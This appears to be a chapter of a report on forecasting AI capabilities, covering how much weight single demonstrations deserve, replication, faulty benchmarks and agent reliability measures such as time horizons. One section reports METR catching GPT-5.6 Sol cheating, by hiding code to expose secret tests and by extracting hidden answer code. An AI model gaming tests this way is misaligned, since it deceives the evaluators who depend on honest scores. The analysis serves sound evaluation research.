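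Both accounts could be accurate, since Claude may have helped even if the Copenhagen group gave it most of what it needed. The result would still be decent evidence for a forecast that AI will be useful to biologists who already have years of results. For a forecast that AI will find such systems on its own, the likelihood ratio depends on what Claude added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI able to make such discoveries would have reached the conclusion 90% of the time with the group's findings in hand, and an AI without that ability 60% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.5. A reader who assumed that Claude had started from nothing might have used 30% and 1%, which gives a ratio of 30.

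Jarred Sumner, who develops Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, gave far more detail about his own case. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes using Claude to translate Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. He discloses at the start that Anthropic owns Bun, that he works at Anthropic, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job.

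The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude in parallel, in four groups of 16, to rewrite 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust in about two days. Each change went through two reviews meant to find faults. The result did not compile at first, so Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Sumner could check the finished program's behaviour with a test suite of a million assertions, which are individual statements about what a program should do. The suite did not depend on the programming language, so it could test the Rust version as well as the Zig one.

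Claude had human supervision during the 11-day port. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner says that for most of that time, and afterwards, he read the outputs by hand to look for bugs and had Claude change its workflow to fix them. Anyone forecasting unsupervised work would want to know how often he stepped in.

The port also had a selection problem. It began as an experiment that Sumner did not expect to work, and if it had failed, the public might never have heard of it. This matters less here, because bad code will not pass a million checks by luck, even over many attempts. There is also evidence from outside the tests: on 19 July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

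The port is strong evidence that an expert with a team of agents can translate a large program in under two weeks, given a complete original and a thorough test suite. It is much weaker evidence that the same team could build a new program from a vague request, where the agents would have neither.

### The case for taking one success seriously

A sceptic can discount a demonstration too much. If someone claims that AI systems cannot do a task at all, one genuine success, known as an existence proof, refutes the claim. The number of private attempts is irrelevant, because an impossible task would still fail after 200 attempts. By Bayes' rule, the claim's odds fall to zero because the success had zero probability if the claim was true.

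A system with a low success rate can also be useful. Tao pointed out that with more than 600 Erdős problems open, solving one or two per cent of them (about 6 to 12) would be an impressive number of contributions. When checking an answer takes little effort, a user can run the system on every problem and keep the answers that pass.

The strongest argument, though, is that a rare success may become common before the forecast's date. In January 2026 Tao wrote that AI successes were "not yet a harbinger" of the median Erdős problem being within reach. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem in geometry. That spring, Physics World reports, an amateur named Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, and it produced a solution. Bloom had corrected OpenAI the previous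 autumn, but he and Adamczewski now call the AI solutions to the unit distance problem and two other well-known ones "a watershed moment".

Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems across mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says the release is now known as the "Mathpocalypse". Less than a year earlier, OpenAI staff had apologised for ten solutions that GPT-5 had only looked up. The count of 372 may fall as mathematicians check the papers, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI itself says results without a formal proof could contain errors. A forecaster would also need to know how many problems the model tried. Even so, anyone who dismissed the January successes as easy problems and left their forecast for the end of 2026 unchanged made a serious mistake.

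The first success in 1954 was genuine too, and a decade of disappointment followed it. A forecaster cannot easily tell from one impressive result whether rapid progress or disappointment will follow. The next few results are more helpful. Georgetown's researchers gave up on the 1954 method once they tried to extend it, whereas AI systems went on to solve Erdős problems that were more famous and had resisted more serious attempts. A genuine first success is therefore a good reason to start counting later successes, and to raise the estimated chance of rapid improvement somewhat in the meantime.

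### When one demonstration is strong evidence

A single demonstration deserves a large likelihood ratio when somebody fixed the task beforehand, the developer counted the attempts, outsiders can check the output, and success would be very unlikely without the ability. The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025 came fairly close to meeting these conditions. The organisers set the six problems, so the AI companies could not choose easy ones. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of them within the contest's time limits, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score. DeepMind's result deserves a slightly larger ratio because it was officially certified, whereas former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. In both cases, a forecaster would still want to know whether the company ran several systems and reported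 the best one.

First Proof is an independent project that tests AI on research mathematics, using problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have never posted online. For the second set, of ten problems, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 30 expert referees then assessed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Tao puts the cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The organisers reported all ten problems, so the result includes the failures. But seven is the combined score of four systems, so a forecast about any one of them should use its own score, which may be lower.

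The most important of these conditions is that success would be very unlikely without the ability. Suppose an incapable system would succeed once in a million attempts. Even after 200 private attempts, its chance of having a success to show is only 0.02%. If a capable system would almost certainly have succeeded by then, a success is still about 5,000 times as likely with the ability as without it.

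Ratios that large are rarely justified, because a system without the ability can succeed for reasons other than luck. The answer may have leaked into the training data, the grader may have made a mistake, or someone may have helped without saying so. If a forecaster thinks such a system had a 2% chance of succeeding for one of these reasons, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.02, or 50, however unlikely success by luck would be. A new test by people who could find a leak or a grading mistake might lower that 2%, but making the task harder will not necessarily do so.

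## Checking that a result can be reproduced

Leaked answers, grading mistakes and undisclosed help are all artefacts, meaning flaws in a test that would produce the reported result whatever the system's real ability. The main protection is replication, in which the same people or others run a new test of the claimed result that could have failed. Different replications catch different problems, so a forecaster has to ask which problems a particular replication could have caught.

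### Four ways to repeat a result

Suppose a developer reports that its agent prepared 45 of 50 sets of company accounts correctly (an invented result). The developer could run the agent on the same 50 companies again. An outside accounting firm could do that without the developer's help, or it could draw 50 new companies. A rival developer could also show that its own agent can do the work. These options form a ladder:

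| Replication | Doubt it removes | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The same team runs the same system again | The success was a lucky run | The team may have set up the test badly or helped the system |
| Outsiders run the system on the same tasks | The developer made a mistake, gave help or left out failures | The tasks may be faulty, or their answers may have leaked |
| Outsiders run the system on new tasks of the same kind | The system knew the answers or exploited faults in the original tasks | Only one developer may be able to build such a system |
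| Another developer's system gets the result | The ability depends on one company's methods | Both systems may have learned the same leaked answers, unless the tasks are new |

A result can be reproduced even when the test has serious faults. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. That is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test properly. But OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty, and matching scores don't reveal such faults, because both groups used the same tasks.

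### How much a possible artefact weakens a result

Suppose a result has a probability of 0.5 if the ability is real and 0.05 if it is not. (All the numbers in this part are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 10, which lifts a 20% forecast to 71%. Now suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of an artefact that would produce the result anyway. Both probabilities go up:

- If the ability is real: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60
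- If it is not: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

The ratio drops to 0.60/0.24 = 2.5, and the forecast rises only to 38%. A one-in-five chance of a bad test cuts the ratio by three quarters, because it makes a false success almost five times as likely but hardly changes the chance of a true one.

| What the forecaster learns after the first result | Combined likelihood ratio | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
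| Nothing more | 2.5 | 38% |
| A re-test rules out the artefact | 10 | 71% |
| The system also succeeds on new tasks that cannot have the artefact | 25 | 86% |
| The system fails on those new tasks | 1.3 | 25% |

The last two rows assume that the new tasks are as hard as the old ones and that luck on one set has no effect on luck on the other.

Running the flawed test again can weaken the evidence. If the system succeeds four times out of four, the ratio falls to 1.25, because a system with a true success rate of half would rarely do that, while the artefact would produce four successes every time. Three successes and one failure would be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of over 500, because the failure rules out an artefact that always produces success. A perfect record from a system that should sometimes fail is therefore a reason to inspect the test.

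### The case of o3 on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. That December, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

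This was already stronger evidence than a developer's own claim, because ARC Prize ran the test and kept its puzzles private. Some doubt remained because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

ARC Prize tested o3 again after OpenAI released it in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles before the testers gave up. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize kept that figure off its leaderboard because the puzzles answered first tended to be easier. With about 30 correct answers and 63 missing, the score on all 100 puzzles could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%.

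Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and regular critic of OpenAI, took the episode as a serious failure of replication. *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate* (Marcus, 2025) quotes ARC Prize's Mike Knoop as saying that the attempt at the high setting had used up a budget of more than $50,000. Marcus was right that customers could not get what OpenAI had shown in December, but the April test did not repeat the December one, because the system had changed. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model and had less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI had also added image input and tuned the model for chat and other products, and it had not trained the model directly on the puzzles. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can tell from the lower scores how much of the December result came from training on the puzzles and how much from the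 extra computing.

The December test was enough to support a forecast that some AI system would pass 75% by the end of 2024. The second test was much better evidence about whether customers would be able to buy such a system by April 2025, and it suggested that they would not.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize has verified 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Anyone who decided in April 2025 that the ability was an illusion would have badly underestimated later progress. These scores still don't show that the December score was free of artefacts, because developers have had years to train on puzzles of this type. Testing conditions also still affect scores on the newer ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day.

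### Faults in the tests themselves

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real issues in 12 open-source software projects. The system gets a description of an issue and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Three engineers reviewed each task before it was included, so the benchmark was checked more carefully than most.

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and described the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. The most common fault was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one case the test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description,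 so a programmer could fix the problem correctly and still fail.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The leading score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. GPT-5.2 also showed signs of inside knowledge. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and for one of them it mentioned details from the software's later release notes in its written reasoning.

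OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from its ID alone. Agreement between rival developers' models is weak evidence on this benchmark, because all three had been trained on some of the answers.

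OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly faulty. A researcher working with AI agents confirmed faults in 200, and human engineers, five to a task, found faults in 249. Some tests were too strict, which lowers a system's score, while others were so weak that an incomplete fix would pass, which raises it. A forecaster therefore cannot correct the score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

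We can still work out how much of the apparent progress the faults could explain. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or from about 170 tasks to 587. By the engineers' higher count, 249 tasks are faulty and 482 are sound. Progress on the sound tasks would be smallest if all 170 early passes were on sound tasks and the later system passed every faulty task. Even then, the pass rate on sound tasks would have doubled, from 35% to 70%.

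This calculation does not cover copying, which can raise scores on sound tasks too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A forecaster would need new, private tasks to find out how much of the remaining rise was real.

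Mathematics benchmarks have similar problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, published a corrected version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier had 50 problems at launch and has 43 in the corrected version. Scores on that tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, so the two scores come from different sets of problems. But the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. If 42% of the hardest problems had been faulty, and the 2025 system should have been given credit for every one, its score would still have been below 50%.

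### How much a score can vary by chance

A test with no faults still gives an imprecise score if it has few problems. For a score *p* on *n* problems, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is:

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The standard error for a system that scores 50% on 43 problems is √(0.25/43) = 0.076, or about 7.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side, so the system's success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many problems. It would be 5 points with 100 problems and 1.8 points with 731.

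Suppose an outsider re-tests the same system on 43 new problems and it scores 40%. A drop of 10 points is ordinary, because both scores have a chance error and the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, though a newspaper might report it as a failure to replicate. o3's drop from 75.7% to 53% on 100 puzzles was more than three times the standard error of that difference, which is about 6.6 points. The changes to the system explain a drop that large much better than luck does.

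Adding problems to a test reduces only sampling error. If the answers have leaked, a test with 10,000 problems will give a very precise score that doesn't measure the intended capability.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

Sometimes the dispute is about what counts as a success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model exposed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

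The 50% time horizon depends on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about four and a half doublings above the lowest, which equals about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. All three figures come from the same runs of the same model, so repeating the runs would not resolve the difference.

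The right scoring rule depends on the purpose. Counting cheating as failure is sensible for someone who wants an agent to prepare accounts, since accounts that only trick the checker are useless. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets past a checker, which matters more to someone worried about computer security. Excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which made the interval very wide.

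METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art, but it based this conclusion mainly on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI had shared. A forecaster who already knew the trend should therefore change their forecast very little because of this test. It would be a mistake to treat the 270 hours as a sign of sudden acceleration, or the 11.3 hours as a sign that progress had stalled.

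An outside tester may also not be fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the test before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to their review, but warns readers against treating the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

### Results that outsiders cannot yet repeat

Developers usually publish their own scores when they announce a model, sometimes before anyone else can use it. Later checks have confirmed some of these scores but not others. The Center for AI Safety matched OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4. On FrontierMath, however, OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch's own evaluation gave 11%, as Marcus points out. OpenAI had run the model at its high reasoning setting with a Python tool, so a difference in set-up may explain some of the gap. Until somebody has checked a self-reported score, it makes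 sense to count it as evidence but with a reduced ratio, as in the example with the 20% chance of an artefact.

OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts are a harder case, because outsiders can check the proofs but cannot repeat the work that produced them. The model is unreleased, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning for those ten. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but outsiders cannot confirm that figure or see how much people helped.

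OpenAI disclosed that it gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 of them, or about 9%. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI released only the results it judged significant enough, so 9% is not quite a success rate. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

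About 42% of the results, or roughly 156, come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. For these results a hidden gap in the reasoning is very unlikely. There are still two things the computer cannot check:

- **Whether the formal statement is the original problem.** A proof can be flawless and prove something easier, as with the Erdős problems that Google DeepMind's agent had misread. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed the match for the collection as a whole. The risk varies from one result to another. The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a mistake, and somebody outside OpenAI has repeated the check.
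- **Whether the paper contains the proof that the computer checked.** A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen examined OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

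The other 58% depend on human readers, and errors have already appeared. Within a day, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three more, one with a sign error and two that relied on that paper, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Because some papers rely on others, the results should not count as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence. For example, Leech and colleagues point out that the claimed solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new and unconfirmed papers from the same release.

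Progress on checking has been slow. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the share with Lean proofs as about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some papers are hard even for specialists to read. One mathematician's colleague could not understand the paper about one of his own favourite problems.

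A forecaster can update before all this checking is finished. Even if every result without a Lean proof were wrong, about 156 would remain, or 4% of the problems tried, provided their formal statements are right. The machine-checked results should therefore get a large likelihood ratio now in a forecast that AI can prove many new theorems. A forecast of how often AI succeeds, or how little help it needs, should move less, because only OpenAI has the records.

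Outsiders cannot check some claims at all. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The Hindustan Times article reports that OpenAI is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it. For now, readers can judge the claim only by how much they trust OpenAI and the committee.

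### Whether replication can keep up with new models

Exact replication may have limited value for forecasting because models change so quickly. By the time outsiders have found the money, run the tests and checked the answers, the developer has usually released a better model. For example, nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could ever run the o3 preview, and its scores are now unremarkable. Someone forecasting AI capabilities in 2028 may reasonably not care exactly what one model could do in 2024.

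For a forecast about ability alone, re-running an old system usually adds little once several newer systems have succeeded on new tasks. Each new model also gives outsiders another chance to check whether the result holds up. But newer results can replace a re-run only if the test is sound. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified remained while one generation of models replaced another, and testing more models would never have removed them.

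Old results also matter when extrapolating from a trend. If the o3 preview's 75.7% reflected general ability, AI systems went from 5% to 76% on ARC-AGI-1 within 2024. If most of that score came from training on the puzzles, much of the rise happened later, and progress in 2024 was slower than it looked. Later scores of 98% are consistent with both histories, but the two histories would lead to different forecasts.

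Developers and testers can keep old results checkable by saving what the model produced. ARC Prize published the o3 preview's attempts from the high-compute test along with the prompt, so researchers can still check them for errors without access to the model. METR could calculate three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had kept the runs and knew which ones involved cheating. If it had kept only the final score, nobody could have seen how much that score depended on how METR counted the cheating.

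## Measuring how reliably the system succeeds

Because a benchmark score is an average, two agents with the same score can differ in reliability, even if outsiders have reproduced the score on new tasks. Suppose both score 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has an even chance of solving any task on each attempt. Once someone had found out which kinds of accounts the first agent can do, a bookkeeper could give it all of those. The bookkeeper would have to check every set of accounts the second agent did.

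These agents differ in reliability, which covers both how consistently a system succeeds on repeated runs and under small changes, and how well people can predict its failures.

### Two agents with the same average

Testers can see the difference only if they run each task several times. If *p* is an agent's chance of success on a task, three measures describe what happens over *k* runs:

- **pass@k** is the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.
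- **pass^k** is the chance that all *k* runs succeed, *p*ᵏ.
- **Outcome consistency** is (2*p* − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always or never solves the task, and 0 if it solves the task half the time.

Testers average each measure over all the tasks. For eight runs per task:

| | Always solves the same half | Solves every task half the time | GPT-5 on two-hour tasks (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
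| Average success | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 50% | 99.6% | 67% |
| pass^8 | 50% | 0.4% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

The GPT-5 column uses METR's breakdown of such tasks, in which the agent always solved one third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. For the tasks it sometimes solved, the column uses an assumed 50% chance of success.

A developer who published only pass@8 could make the second agent look almost perfect, even though it would almost never succeed eight times in a row. GPT-5 is more like the first agent. Giving it eight attempts instead of one would raise its share of solved tasks from 50% to 67%, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

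Outcome consistency is easy to misread because an agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1. If the agent improves until it solves every task half the time, its consistency drops to 0. Pass^k avoids this problem because it rises only when the success rate on a task rises.

A very high average success rate also guarantees fairly high reliability on repeated runs. If the average is *a*, pass^k must be at least *a*ᵏ and outcome consistency at least (2*a* − 1)². At an average of 98%, pass^8 is therefore at least 85% and outcome consistency at least 0.92. This partly supports the view that more capable systems will become consistent without special effort. The separate measures are most useful when the average success rate is in the middle of the range, as it still is for many agents on difficult work.

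### What the Princeton researchers measured

At Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They defined twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
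- **Robustness:** whether the agent keeps succeeding when its tools fail, when data arrive in a different format and when the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed, and a score that combines the two.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm it does when it breaks one.

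Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times and reworded each request in five ways. In one set of runs, they made tools and connections fail with a probability of 20%.

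Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because an average would hide a rare disaster.

Agents often solved a task on one run and failed it on another. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when a user worded the same request differently. Recent models' confidence matched their success rates more closely than that of earlier models, and they broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

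The finding should make a forecaster doubt that a higher benchmark score means an equally large gain in dependability. It is weaker evidence that dependability has stalled, partly because outcome consistency can fall as an agent improves, as when an agent that always failed a task starts to succeed half the time. Five runs per task also give only a rough estimate of consistency. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because many sets of five runs would be lopsided by chance.

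Kwa and colleagues interpreted progress differently when they introduced the time horizon, attributing the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Both findings could be right, because an agent that catches more of its own errors during a task will finish longer tasks but may still succeed on some runs and fail on others at the hardest tasks it can manage.

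Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness per benchmark, and the newest models they tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are older than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since published success rates from its own research work, but it did not report the Princeton measures. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

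Success rates varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models. A manager who knows these rates can foresee many of the failures, and predictability is one part of reliability. But the rates don't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents as the models improved.

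### Why long tasks expose unreliability

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a ten-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time, if one uncorrected mistake is enough to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this idea into a model of METR's results. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon is its half-life:

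P(success on a task of length *t*) = 0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀)

Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any other success rate *p* is:

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

The table applies this formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The last two columns show how long each horizon takes to reach 12 hours.

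| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon for this agent | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 3 h 52 min | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.152 | 1 h 49 min | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 10 min | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 1 min | 66 months | 34 months |

If Ord's model were right, we could calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon instead of measuring it. METR's 80% horizons provide a test of the model. The figures below come from METR's original set of tasks. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) relays those for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*.

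| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The model fits the first agent fairly well and the last one badly, with a prediction more than three times too long. METR calculates both horizons from one fitted curve, so a large gap between them means the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but failed a fifth of those that take half an hour.

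Differences between tasks could produce this pattern. Suppose an agent's half-life is 500 hours on half of all tasks, the easy ones, and 40 minutes on the other half, the hard ones. It fails at a constant rate on every task, as Ord assumed. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks is 4 hours 49 minutes, because at that length it fails nearly all the hard tasks and almost none of the easy ones. Its 80% horizon is only 29 minutes, because at that length it already fails about 40% of the hard tasks. Such an agent would need help with one kind of task rather than with long tasks in general.

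### How uncertain the 99% horizon is

Ord had mentioned in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks could distort the curve. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis had added a second parameter, *k*, for how the failure rate changes during a task, and found that the rate seemed to fall as the task went on. The formula becomes:

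*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ( ln(*p*) / ln(0.5) )^(1/*k*)

With *k* = 1, the formula reduces to the constant rate. Estimates of *k* for AI agents clustered around 0.6. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a *k* of 0.6 would give a 99% horizon of about 37 seconds, compared with 10 minutes under a constant rate. METR's own type of curve fits the data about equally well, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the new formula's. He therefore calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

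The apparent fall in the failure rate might not be real. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a falling failure rate within each task and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can give exactly the same curve, however much data METR collects. Repeated runs of the same task can help tell these explanations apart. If every task had its own constant failure rate, the length at which an agent has an even chance of four successes in four runs would be four times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. An analysis that Zhao cites found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

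Repeated runs agree more often than constant rates would predict, even with easy and hard tasks mixed together. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of METR's sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. One explanation is that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises faster than the time it takes a person, so each task tends to be either well within the agent's ability or well beyond it. Another is that errors build up within a task. Testers could distinguish between these explanations by running the same task at several lengths.

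Zhao's conclusions rest on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. On the newer set of tasks, the evidence for the leading models disappears if the analysis includes only tasks with measured human completion times. The paper is a preprint by one author, who says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, code and writing. It gives good reason to distrust a 99% horizon calculated from a 50% one, but it is not a good basis for choosing a replacement.

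METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at lower rates, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so similar. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%, according to Ord's 2025 paper.

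Claude Opus 4.5 briefly seemed to contradict this. Its 50% horizon was almost five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while its 80% horizon had not even doubled. But dependability kept improving. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at about 4 hours on METR's chart, roughly nine times that of Opus 4.5. That figure is rough, and METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but neither fact could account for so large an increase. The gap between the two horizons for a single model is too noisy to support a forecast. Naam's much shorter 80% horizons for real research work at Google and OpenAI are a better reason for caution about when agents will be dependable in ordinary jobs.

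### Building a dependable system from an undependable agent

A business needs dependable results, and it may not care how many runs fail along the way. It could have the agent try again after a failure, take a vote among several runs, or check each result automatically and discard the bad ones. If these remedies work, a forecast based on single runs will be too pessimistic. (The numbers in the examples that follow are invented.)

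Retrying a task helps only if the agent sometimes succeeds at it and something recognises the success. An agent with an even chance on every task succeeds at least once in eight runs 99.6% of the time, and a perfect checker would find that success. An agent that always fails the same half of the tasks gains nothing on them from extra runs. METR's data suggest that many agents are closer to the second case, at least when the model and harness stay the same. A different model, or a harness with better tools, might solve tasks that the original setup never does.

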